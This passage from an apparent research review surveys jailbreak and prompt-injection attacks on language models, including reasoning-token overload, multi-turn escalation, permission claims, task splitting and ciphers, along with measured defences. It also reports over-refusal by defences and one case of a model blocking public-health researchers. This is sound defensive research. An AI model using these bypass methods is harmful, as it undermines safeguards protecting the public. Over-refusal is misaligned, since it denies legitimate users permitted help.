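Some attackers try to make a model reason for longer than it needs to. A company that runs a chatbot or coding agent pays for every reasoning token, so an attacker can raise its costs and slow its service even if the model produces no harmful output. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) did this with a form of prompt injection, hiding harmless but laborious problems in material that a model reads while it works, such as a web page.

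On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, OpenAI's o1 used an average of 160 reasoning tokens without the attack and 7,440 with it, about 46 times as many. It answered every question correctly in both cases. Coding agents also reasoned for longer, up to 12.7 times longer for OpenCode running on the model Kimi K2.6 and up to 2.8 times longer for Claude Code. Their programs still passed all the tests.

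Models didn't always reason longer on problems that people find harder. Three models averaged about 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku and 8,900 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

These results are evidence against a simple version of the overload theory, in which thousands of tokens of irrelevant reasoning leave a model unable to work properly. Accuracy stayed high partly because the attackers chose problems that would leave the answers intact. Accuracy sometimes fell on harder questions. Claude 3.7's accuracy on murder mysteries, for instance, fell from 80% to 66%, although its reasoning was only about three times as long. Across the models and tasks, accuracy did not fall most where the reasoning was longest.

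Kumar and colleagues measured correct answers rather than refusals, and their traces were mostly shorter than the longest ones in the dilution experiment. A useful next step would be to put their harmless problems before plainly worded harmful requests. This would add long reasoning without disguising the request, a comparison missing from the puzzle attack.

### From small open models to large closed ones

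Everything publicly known about the refusal signal comes from open models, because outsiders can't read the activations of closed ones. Most of the open models studied have between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Companies also don't usually show the full reasoning of closed models, so outsiders can't replace parts of it and see how the output changes. Refusal dilution may explain why the puzzle attack worked on the four proprietary models, but nobody has measured it in them.

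Weng and colleagues saw the same division between recognising harm and producing a refusal in models from three families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Because the pattern held across these differences in size and training, it could well appear in larger transformers. Findings about where in the trace a refusal fails seem less likely to carry over. The sudden drop at the end appeared in poorly aligned models and hardly at all in better aligned ones. The first sentence was often decisive in a small copy of DeepSeek-R1 with no documented safety training of its own, but much less so in GPT-OSS-20B. Closed models from the leading companies have had far more safety training than that copy, so they probably have more in common with GPT-OSS-20B and the better aligned models.

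*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models were less robust than smaller ones when researchers inserted short, irrelevant thoughts into their reasoning. In a simple jailbreak test of this kind, the smallest model in each family resisted best. A weakness that looks mild in a small model may therefore be worse in a large one.

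Experiments on small models are most useful for understanding closed ones when they produce predictions about behaviour that anyone with access can test. Under gradual dilution, refusals of a fixed request should fall steadily as the harmless puzzle before it gets longer. If the decision is made in the reasoning text, refusals should depend mainly on whether the model considers the request before answering, and asking it to first restate the request in plain words should restore many refusals.

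## Evidence from deployed systems and professional testers

In laboratory experiments, researchers usually choose a method in advance and try it on a model without added filters. Criminals, paid testers and government institutes use whatever works, often against products with filters around the model. Their results show which attacks matter in practice and how much effort an attacker needs. It is harder to tell from them why an attack works, because these attackers change many things at once.

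### What criminals type

In August 2026 Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published an analysis of prompt logs from the computers of attackers who had been using coding agents and chat models. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers got past safeguards by splitting malicious tasks across several sessions and by claiming ownership, presumably of the systems they were attacking. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, a blog post by Convective, a consultancy that builds safeguards, says that attackers usually just told the model "I'm allowed to do this" and the model complied.

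Neither claiming permission nor splitting up a task overloads a model. A claim of permission adds only a few words and resembles the appeals to authority in the persuasion experiments. Splitting a task makes each request simpler, and it probably works because each part looks harmless by itself.

The logs come from hackers, who often ask for help with things that are legal for a system's owner but criminal for anyone else. Claiming permission without proof may work much less well for someone asking about nerve agents. Investigators also had logs only from attackers whose computers they could reach, and more careful attackers may work differently.

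Zhu, Wang and colleagues note in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that older collections of jailbreaks shared online consist mostly of role-play templates. People share prompts they find clever or effective, while a log should also include the dull ones. The contrast between these collections and logs therefore doesn't prove that attackers have changed their methods.

### Cisco's multi-turn tests

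Another Cisco team tested 15 closed models from five companies (Conley and Chang, *Proprietary Problems*, May 2026). The team used the models' APIs, without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and took part in about 97 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to its replies. Each conversation contained about five attacks, and the multi-turn rate is the share of these attacks that succeeded.

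| Model | Success of single prompts | Success of multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A low attack success rate on single prompts doesn't guarantee a low rate in conversation. Single-prompt attacks succeeded almost equally often on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4.

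All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-prompt attacks. That would be strange if both tests had the same goals, because an attacker with several turns could open with the best single prompt. The two sets of attacks probably differed in topic and difficulty, so the gap between a model's two rates does not measure the effect of extra turns alone. It is safer to compare different models on the same test.

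Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. This seems inconsistent with the idea that long reasoning traces generally weaken refusals, and it agrees with the OpenAI experiments, in which more reasoning often made models more robust. However, the result comes from one model, and the reasoning setting may change more than the length of the trace.

Attack success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Averaged over all 15 models, role-play had the highest success rate of the five strategy families, at 29.9%, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.0%. Within each strategy family, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

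None of these numbers estimates how often such attacks succeed in everyday use. Conley and Chang chose their prompts partly for their high success rates, and they relied on existing labels of success without rechecking them.

*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by gradually steering each conversation around the restrictions, in no more than five turns. The headline gives a success rate of 88%, but that number matches the rate for Grok across all topics in the May report, which makes it unreliable as a success rate for biological weapons. The five-turn figure describes only the successful conversations, so it doesn't show how many failed or whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

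The same article reports that Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. Evidently, a product's safeguards can fail against a patient attacker and still block people with legitimate requests.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Professional testers also record the time or money they spend, since a success rate doesn't show how hard an attack was to find. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the safeguards of leading systems in partnership with their developers. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the testers had found one in every system they had tested.

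The institute compared how much effort it took to get two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, to answer requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system, using an already public weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

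This comparison is good evidence that a well-funded defence can make attacks much harder. It is weaker evidence of a general trend, because it covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended topics. Luck also affects how quickly a team finds a single attack. The institute found much less progress on other topics and on open-weight models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team (the people who attack systems to test them) reported that jailbreaking the latest models took from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the company.

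More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. We would expect a closer relationship if most jailbreaks worked by exhausting a model's capacity, although few of the competition's attacks may have tried to overload the models. The institute attributes robustness mainly to the effort companies put into their defences.

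FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measured jailbreaking effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026), it split known jailbreaks into their components and wrote software to recombine them. It sent four leading models several hundred thousand prompts, including requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

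Finding a jailbreak that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58, and finding one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. Finding a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its software would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, which is over 240 times the $58 spent on Grok 4.5.

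These prices apply to an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some models. It also chose not to use some attacks, which might have worked on the two models that resisted the others.

Since 2024, the best-defended systems have become much harder to break on the most dangerous topics, and a successful attacker now needs new ideas as well as time. Other leading models have stayed easy to break. Some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's tests used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. The size of the overall change is unknown because nobody has run the same test on every generation of models, and hours of expert work can't be compared directly with the effort of an automated search.

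### Competing claims about Fable 5

Within days of Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026, several people said they had jailbroken it. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes a claim by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker. Pliny posted what looked like harmful material on hacking and chemistry, along with a text said to be the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic replied that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, and did not confirm that the instructions were authentic. Posted examples can't settle such a dispute unless someone independent reproduces them and checks whether the content is dangerous.

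According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Xander Davies, who leads the AI Security Institute's red team, also posted that within a few hours the team had a jailbreak for Fable 5 that drew malicious answers to single questions, and that it had made "substantial progress" towards a universal one. This claim deserves more weight because it comes from a professional team with a record of published tests, but a short post is not a documented result. The "few hours" also isn't comparable with the seven hours for the earlier system, because that attack was universal.

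On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June when the government lifted the controls, attributes them to a report from researchers at Amazon. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE instead reported a belief that the institute's work had prompted the order.

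Anthropic considers this a minor jailbreak. In its tests, weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the eight models, which makes the claim easier to check. It then trained a new classifier, a separate model that screens requests and replies, and reports that this blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests.

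The episode showed that "jailbroken" can mean very different things. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can already do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

The Amazon technique would score low on this scale's first criterion, whatever its success rate. Most academic studies report only a success rate, which doesn't correspond to any of the four criteria. Anthropic also opened a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 that relate to hacking.

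### The jailbreak tax

Even a successful jailbreak may leave a model less useful. The accuracy a model loses under a jailbreak is called the jailbreak tax. It is directly relevant to overload because a prompt that used up a model's capacity should also make its answers worse.

Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks in May 2026. Fifteen came from the company's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses, five from professional testing organisations, and eight from published papers and posts. The researchers tested each jailbreak on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice benchmarks that mostly cover biology. They chose harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, so lower scores should reflect the difficulty of working under the jailbreak. They also asked every question in ten ways, such as telling the model to decode the text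 first, and kept the best score with and without the jailbreak.

The tax can be expressed as an absolute or a relative loss:

absolute loss = normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy

relative loss = absolute loss / normal accuracy

If a pupil normally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but only 60 in a noisy room, the absolute loss is 20 percentage points and the relative loss is 25%.

The table gives average accuracy across all the jailbreaks for the weakest model and for the strongest, which ran at its maximum thinking effort. The benchmarks are ordered from the one where reasoning helped least to the one where it helped most.

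| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 20.4 percentage points (33.1% in relative terms), and Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 points (7.7%). Most of the loss on Opus came from CloningScenarios, a set of long problems about planning work with DNA. On the other four benchmarks, Opus's relative loss averaged about 3.5%.

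The models in between followed the same order, with average relative losses, calculated from the same scores, of about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 lost about 11% without the extra thinking, so part of its advantage over Haiku in the headline figures comes from the thinking setting.

Multiple-choice tests probably understate how much disguising a question hurts a model's performance. A model that understood nothing would still answer about a quarter of four-option questions correctly by guessing. In many of the tests, the model also saw the answer options in plain text after working on the disguised question, which wouldn't happen for someone who wanted written instructions. If guessing accounts for 25 points of each of Haiku's scores on GPQA Diamond, its accuracy above chance fell from 39.6 to 14.1 points, a loss of 64% instead of 39%.

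### Longer prompts and harder questions

Zhu and colleagues also found that the number of tokens a jailbreak added strongly predicted relative loss, with a rank correlation of 0.69. (A value of 1 would mean that the jailbreaks fall in the same order by length and by loss, and 0 that the two orders are unrelated.) The relationship held among the 19 jailbreaks that use ciphers (0.59) and among the other nine (0.72).

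The researchers measured how unusual each prompt's wording was by its probability under Sonnet 4.5, and found no significant correlation with lost accuracy, even after controlling for length. This fits the overload theory better than a theory based on unfamiliar text. But the result concerns accuracy on harmless questions, so it doesn't count against mismatched generalisation, which is a theory about refusals.

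Prompt length is also a rough measure of load, because a cipher that replaces each letter with several symbols makes the prompt both longer and harder to read. In a check of GPQA transcripts from three models, success at decoding the question correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79). Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Much of Haiku's loss of accuracy therefore came from failing to understand the question, rather than from having too little capacity left to answer it.

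The relative loss of accuracy seemed larger on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning raised normal accuracy by about 25 points, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where reasoning raised it by only about one point. For Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus models, the rank correlation between the benefit of reasoning and the loss was 0.90. For Haiku it was 0.30, probably because Haiku often failed before it began to reason.

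Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they used only five benchmarks. They propose, but did not test, that complex jailbreaks take up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up over several steps. Question length may also explain the result on CloningScenarios, where the typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens, several times more than on any other benchmark.

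The researchers also ran a preliminary test with an agent that had to complete open-ended biology tasks using tools and helper agents. They used a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and tried nine of the jailbreaks on 30 tasks each. The average relative loss was 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice questions. For the cipher jailbreaks, they had the agent work in cipher throughout, because a monitor could easily read a plain-text record of its work.

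This suggests that even a strong model performs much worse when the extra work continues through a long task. However, the agents followed the instruction only partly, staying in code for an average of 28% to 77% of their turns, depending on the cipher. A skilled attacker might find a method that reduces performance less, and full compliance might have reduced it more.

### What the tax means for overload

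The results support part of the overload theory. Complex prompts make weaker models worse at ordinary questions, and longer prompts tend to have a larger effect. Upadhayay and colleagues had reported a similar drop in performance with their own load tasks, and Anthropic's evidence shows the same effect with jailbreaks that testers wrote to break a real product.

The evidence here also goes against the theory's claim that this strain is what makes refusals fail. The strongest attack in the collection got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers nearly every time but reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2% at maximum thinking. This adds to the evidence from low-load prompts that overload isn't necessary for failure.

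The AI Security Institute independently reached a similar result. Its universal jailbreaks drew out forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work on older models in which many-shot jailbreaking barely reduced accuracy, even though it adds a lot of text. In that work, some attacks that merely rephrase the request reduced accuracy by more than 90%, perhaps because rephrasing can change what the model is asked to do.

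Overload could still be enough to cause failure in some cases. Researchers could test this by measuring refusals and accuracy under the same jailbreaks and checking whether those that reduce accuracy the most also prevent the most refusals. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test with 25 harmful biology prompts, but they recorded whether a classifier blocked the exchange. Most of the jailbreaks hardly ever got past the classifier, however much they reduced accuracy. Because the classifier is a separate model, this result doesn't show how overload affected the Claude models' own tendency to refuse.

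The many ciphers in the collection also have a simpler explanation than overload. A cipher can hide a request from a classifier that cannot read it, while a more capable model behind the classifier can. One elaborate cipher got past the classifiers between 52% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. That loss is a drawback for attackers, whose most useful methods leave the model able to answer. This suggests that they use ciphers to hide requests rather than to strain the model.

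The jailbreak tax, the loss of capability that a jailbreak can cause, offers developers little protection either. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing each combination of model, jailbreak and type of task before assuming that a jailbroken model is less dangerous. They tested models from only one company, but more capable models from other companies probably also cope better with complicated prompts.

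### A record made mostly of successes

Attackers usually report only what worked. Bug bounties reward successful jailbreaks and leave no public count of failed ones, and people who spend an evening failing to break a new model seldom post about it. The missing failures can badly distort how important a method appears.

Ciphers account for 19 of the 28 jailbreaks, but that can't show they are effective, because the count leaves out failed attempts. Ciphers may be common only because many bounty hunters tried them, or because the company's filters stopped simpler prompts. For example, suppose testers make 10,000 attempts with ciphers and 10 succeed, while 100 attempts with a plain claim of permission produce 5 successes. A collection of the successful prompts would contain twice as many ciphers, although the plain claim worked 50 times as often per attempt.

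Research papers have a similar bias. In a literature search that ended in August 2026, Mia and colleagues found 271 candidate studies or methods on attacks and 88 on defences. Researchers can publish a new jailbreak but probably not an overloading prompt that failed on every model, so published success rates likely overstate how well overload attacks work in general.

Criminals also have a strong incentive to keep working jailbreaks secret, because developers fix the ones they learn about. Public collections therefore omit some working jailbreaks and include many that no longer work. The logs that Talos studied are valuable because the attackers did not choose to publish them.

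Tests that fix the amount of effort in advance avoid much of this problem, because a failed attack then counts as a result. FAR.AI's failure to break two models and the number of hours the AI Security Institute spent on each system are both informative for that reason. Nobody has yet given professional testers equal time to attack the same product with overloading prompts and with simple ones, and counted every attempt. Such a test would show whether adding load gives an attacker any practical advantage.

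## Tests of defences

Developers can defend a model by adding text to its prompt, by training it further, or by screening requests and replies with separate software. Any of these can block harmless requests, make good answers worse or slow the system down, and an attack success rate measures none of these side effects. Most researchers have tested defences against ordinary jailbreaks, so there is much less evidence on how well defences work against prompts built to overload a model.

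### Refusals and warnings added to the prompt

Xu and colleagues tested two defences against their own overload attacks. For the in-context defence, they gave the model one or two short examples of a harmful request being refused. For the defensive instruction, they added a sentence to the standing instructions telling the model to consider anything unsafe in the request before answering. The table shows how often their puzzles succeeded on AdvBench.

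| Model | No defence | One example | Two examples | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88.3% | 46.5% | 42.6% | 61.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% |
| MPT 7B Chat | 45.2% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 37.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 50.2% | 51.2% | 35.5% | 74.1% |
| Guanaco 7B | 83.8% | 83.4% | 88.5% | 89.3% |

The examples of refusal helped most on ChatGPT and Llama 2 13B, which had been through the most safety training. They did not help on Guanaco, which had none. When the attack used milder wording instead of a puzzle, one example raised its success rate on Guanaco from 47.9% to 88.8%. Such examples may mainly strengthen a tendency to refuse that training has already created.

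The keyword rule probably makes this defence look more effective than it is, because the example refusals contain the phrases the rule looks for. If a model copied the apology and then answered anyway, the rule would still count the response as a refusal. Xu and colleagues also did not check whether either defence made the models refuse harmless requests.

Both ideas come from research on cognitive load. The paper compares the examples to worked examples in teaching, and the warning to closing one's eyes to shut out distractions. But neither defence makes the puzzle easier, and both make the prompt longer. Learning from the examples explains the drop on ChatGPT better than a lighter cognitive load does.

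Newer models respond better to a reminder to behave safely. Mia and colleagues compared 16 defences on two small models. They measured attack success on Llama 3.1 8B using nine attacks with 50 harmful requests each, and over-refusal using the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which look risky at first sight. The reminder cut average attack success on Llama from 34% to 6.4%, but raised over-refusal from 8% to 22%. Examples of refusals cut attack success only to 20.2% and left over-refusal about the same, at 7.2%.

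### A single refusal at the end

Examples of refusal work much better when they come after the user's request. Chen and colleagues added a single fixed example there, so that the last thing the model read before replying was a refusal of some other harmful request. They tested this against many-shot jailbreaking, a variant of it, and two multi-turn attacks.

On Llama 3.1 8B, average success across the four attacks and two sets of requests fell from 76.7% to 2.8%. Ten safe examples elsewhere in the prompt lowered it only to 66.5%. Position made most of the difference. With many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench, one safe example had these effects:

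| Position of the safe example | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the request | 4.2% |

The defence added about 0.05 seconds per reply and raised over-refusal on XSTest only from 9.0% to 9.2%. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. The model must therefore still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, because a general push towards refusing would have shown up in those tests.

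Chen and colleagues explain the result with their theory that examples act like small training steps:

shift at the request ≈ shift from the harmful examples + shift from the safe example

This explanation can't be quite right for the Llama and Qwen models tested. In these models, a token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so an example placed after the request can affect the reply but not the activations of the request itself. A simpler explanation is that the most recent text strongly influences a model's reply.

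The simple Bayesian theory doesn't fit well either. If every example counted equally, one refusal would cancel only one harmful example, yet the attack's success rate stayed at about 4% or lower with up to 256 harmful examples. Chen and colleagues propose that a refusal has an unusually large effect because safety training teaches models to give nearly the same response to many different harmful requests.

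It is unclear how many harmful examples the main results used. They are labelled as using 32, but a later test gives the same undefended rates at 64 examples for Llama and 256 for Qwen2.5 7B. The main experiments also used attacks that were not designed to get around this defence. An attacker who knew that every prompt ended with the same refusal could try to make the model discount it.

### Putting the request last

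Shah and colleagues advise putting the user's request after a long document. They based this advice on experiments that moved requests around in attack prompts, and did not test it in a real interface.

Placing the request last works only when the software knows which part of the text is the request. A tool with separate boxes for the document and the question can put them in either order, but someone typing the whole message into a chat window decides the order themselves. This defence would also do nothing against the attack by Upadhayay and colleagues, which already puts the harmful question after the extra tasks.

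Agents need a similar defence, because their goal usually comes first in the context and each step adds text after it. In early tests by Shah and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same request was part of a long history of steps. A developer could repeat the goal at the end of the context before each step. This might restore some refusals, but it might also help the agent complete the harmful tasks it doesn't refuse. Hadeliya and colleagues found that two agents did harmful tasks better when the task came after the padding.

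### Training against many-shot attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to remove the weakness from the model itself by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with a refusal, or with a polite answer where the earlier replies had been insults. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, which they included to preserve the model's other abilities.

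They also tested a simpler defence. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and a company hosting a model can delete these markers from anything a user types. The attacker must then invent other labels for the fake dialogue. The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated appropriate after the longest attacks, which had 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of questions.

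| Type of attack | No defence | Markers deleted | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

The second and third sets of questions came from sources not used in training, so the fine-tuning did more than teach the model to recognise particular questions. Deleting the markers did surprisingly well on its own, but Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this was because the small model could not interpret the invented labels. A larger model might be able to, and the protection would then disappear.

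Unlike the safety training that Anil and colleagues studied, this fine-tuning flattened the power-law curve, and on some sets the harmful reply stopped becoming more likely as examples were added. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the attacks with invented labels in their training data, because training without them did not generalise. On the first set of questions, the harmful reply still became more likely with more examples. They estimate that jailbreaks would return there at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Their tests went up to about 8,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current models accept.

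The fine-tuning had mild side effects. Over-refusal went down, and the model could still learn a new task from examples in its prompt. But in long, harmless conversations, Claude rated the original model's reply better about 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's better about 22% of the time, apparently because the fine-tuned model's replies had less explanation and fewer lists.

Ackerman and Panickssery tried two other approaches that did not work out. The first was steering the model's activations to help it tell its own words from the user's, but the steering was either too weak to matter or strong enough to disrupt normal conversation. The second was training the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful replies, so that it would learn to tell them apart from its own. This flattened the curve very effectively, but they dropped it because the model might have been learning the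 harmful behaviour.

### Training on other adversarial prompts

Training against attacks spread over several turns has caused more over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Chen and colleagues tested MUSE, which fine-tunes a model on such attacks. After about four hours of training, average attack success on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.7% to 30.3%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 9% to 28%. Over-refusal also rose in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense experiments as they added more refusals to the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery's model avoided this, possibly because they added harmless conversations to its training data.

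Training protects best against attacks that resemble the training examples. When Qi and colleagues taught a model to recover from a harmful opening, prefilling attacks almost stopped working, but optimised strings still succeeded about half as often as before. If this holds for overload attacks, developers would have to include extra tasks, lookup tables and puzzles in the training data. None of the training methods described here did so. A simple experiment would be to train a model on attacks that use easy but unusual extra tasks, then test it on attacks that use hard ones. If the model resisted those too, unfamiliarity would explain the attacks' success better than overload.

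### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Some developers train reasoning models to recall written safety rules and apply them to the request in their reasoning trace before they answer, although the benefit of longer reasoning is disputed. This training should help most when a request is disguised but clearly breaks a rule, because the model can use the trace to work out what the user is asking for.

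This training doesn't make a model safe by itself. GPT-OSS-20B, which had it, rarely complied with plain harmful requests but complied with more than half of the humanities rewrites. There is no copy of the model without the training to compare it with, so we can't tell how much higher that rate would have been.

A developer can get a similar effect without training by prompting the model to analyse the intention behind a request before it replies. In the tests by Mia and colleagues, this cut average attack success on Llama 3.1 8B from 34% to 4.2%, one of the larger reductions. But the models also seemed to find bad intentions in harmless requests. Over-refusal rose from 8% to 32.4% on Llama and from 2.4% to 23.2% on Qwen3.5 4B. Qwen's average response time rose from 72 to 165 seconds.

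This defence would be a good test of the overload theory because it adds another task. The extra analysis could make things worse if a model fails because it has too much to do, but restating the request in plain words should help if the model fails because the request is disguised. Mia and colleagues did not use overload attacks, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

### Perplexity filters and randomised copies

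A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds very hard to predict:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gives to each token of the prompt. The perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 5%, and 1,000 if every token has a probability of 0.1%. The gibberish strings that automated search produces have a high perplexity, so a filter can catch them.

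Perplexity filters do little to stop attacks written in fluent language. Chen and colleagues found that one lowered the average attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B only from 76.7% to 68.3%, and it delayed each reply by almost a second. Xu and colleagues' puzzles are also written in ordinary sentences, so a filter would probably miss them.

SmoothLLM, another defence, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each copy, and goes by the majority of the replies. The method relies on optimised strings no longer working when their characters are changed. If an attack works in 20% of altered copies, voting across five independent copies reduces its success rate to about 6%. But if it works in 80% of copies, as a story or a persuasive argument might, voting raises its success rate to about 94%.

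In tests by Mia and colleagues, SmoothLLM lowered the average success rate of attacks from 34% to 20%. It cut one cipher attack from 40% to 6%, presumably because changing a few characters spoils a cipher, but an attack that hides requests in code only fell from 62% to 60%. SmoothLLM also raised the success rate of plainly harmful requests from 2.5% to 8.0%, perhaps because a damaged word is less likely to trigger a refusal. Running several copies increased Llama's average response time from 14 seconds to 59, and Qwen's to almost 14 minutes.

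Paraphrasing the whole prompt before the model sees it was far more effective, cutting the average attack success rate to 0.7%. It also made the model much less useful, raising over-refusal from 8% to 33% and lowering a combined score for relevance, quality and helpfulness from 76% to 47%. Paraphrasing might be the best of these defences against overload attacks, since a good paraphrase could remove both the disguise and the extra tasks, but nobody has tested it on them.

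### Llama Guard 2 and overloaded prompts

Upadhayay and colleagues tested their attack on Llama Guard 2, a safeguard classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It flagged none of the overloaded prompts as harmful. It did better on the replies, but still let through up to 45% of those that the attack program had recorded as harmful.

Llama Guard 2's failure on prompts is evidence for disguise more than for overload. The classifier only had to label the text as safe or unsafe, not write out numbers or multiply them, so those tasks could not have used up its capacity in the way the theory describes. It did have to find a harmful question hidden among irrelevant markers. Running the classifier on the disguised question alone would show whether the extra tasks made any difference.

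The 45% figure may overstate how badly Llama Guard 2 failed on replies. Upadhayay and colleagues found that different judge models disagreed about many of the replies recorded as harmful, so Llama Guard 2 may have been right to pass some of them. They also didn't report how often Llama Guard 2 blocked harmless text in the same format.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers show that a company can achieve much more by training a screening system for a narrow purpose. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. They used a language model to write thousands of harmful and harmless examples based on the list. They then translated and reworded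 these examples and added known kinds of jailbreak, including long ones.

They used the examples to train two classifiers. One checks the prompt. The other reads the reply as the model writes it and estimates at each token whether the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as

max(p₁, p₂, …, p_t) > threshold

where p_t is the estimate after t tokens. The user can see the reply as it appears, and the system can still cut it off partway.

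The company invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but none got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to show a successful attack, but a software error had let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

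The version that faced the 3,000 hours of attacks refused far too many requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical one and tested it automatically instead, with jailbreaks it had not seen in training. The guarded model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing.

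### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers had got past the earlier design. Some scattered pieces of a request through harmless text, and others had the model answer in a code that made no sense without the prompt. Separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply can miss what is clear only when the two are read together. The researchers replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply alongside the prompt.

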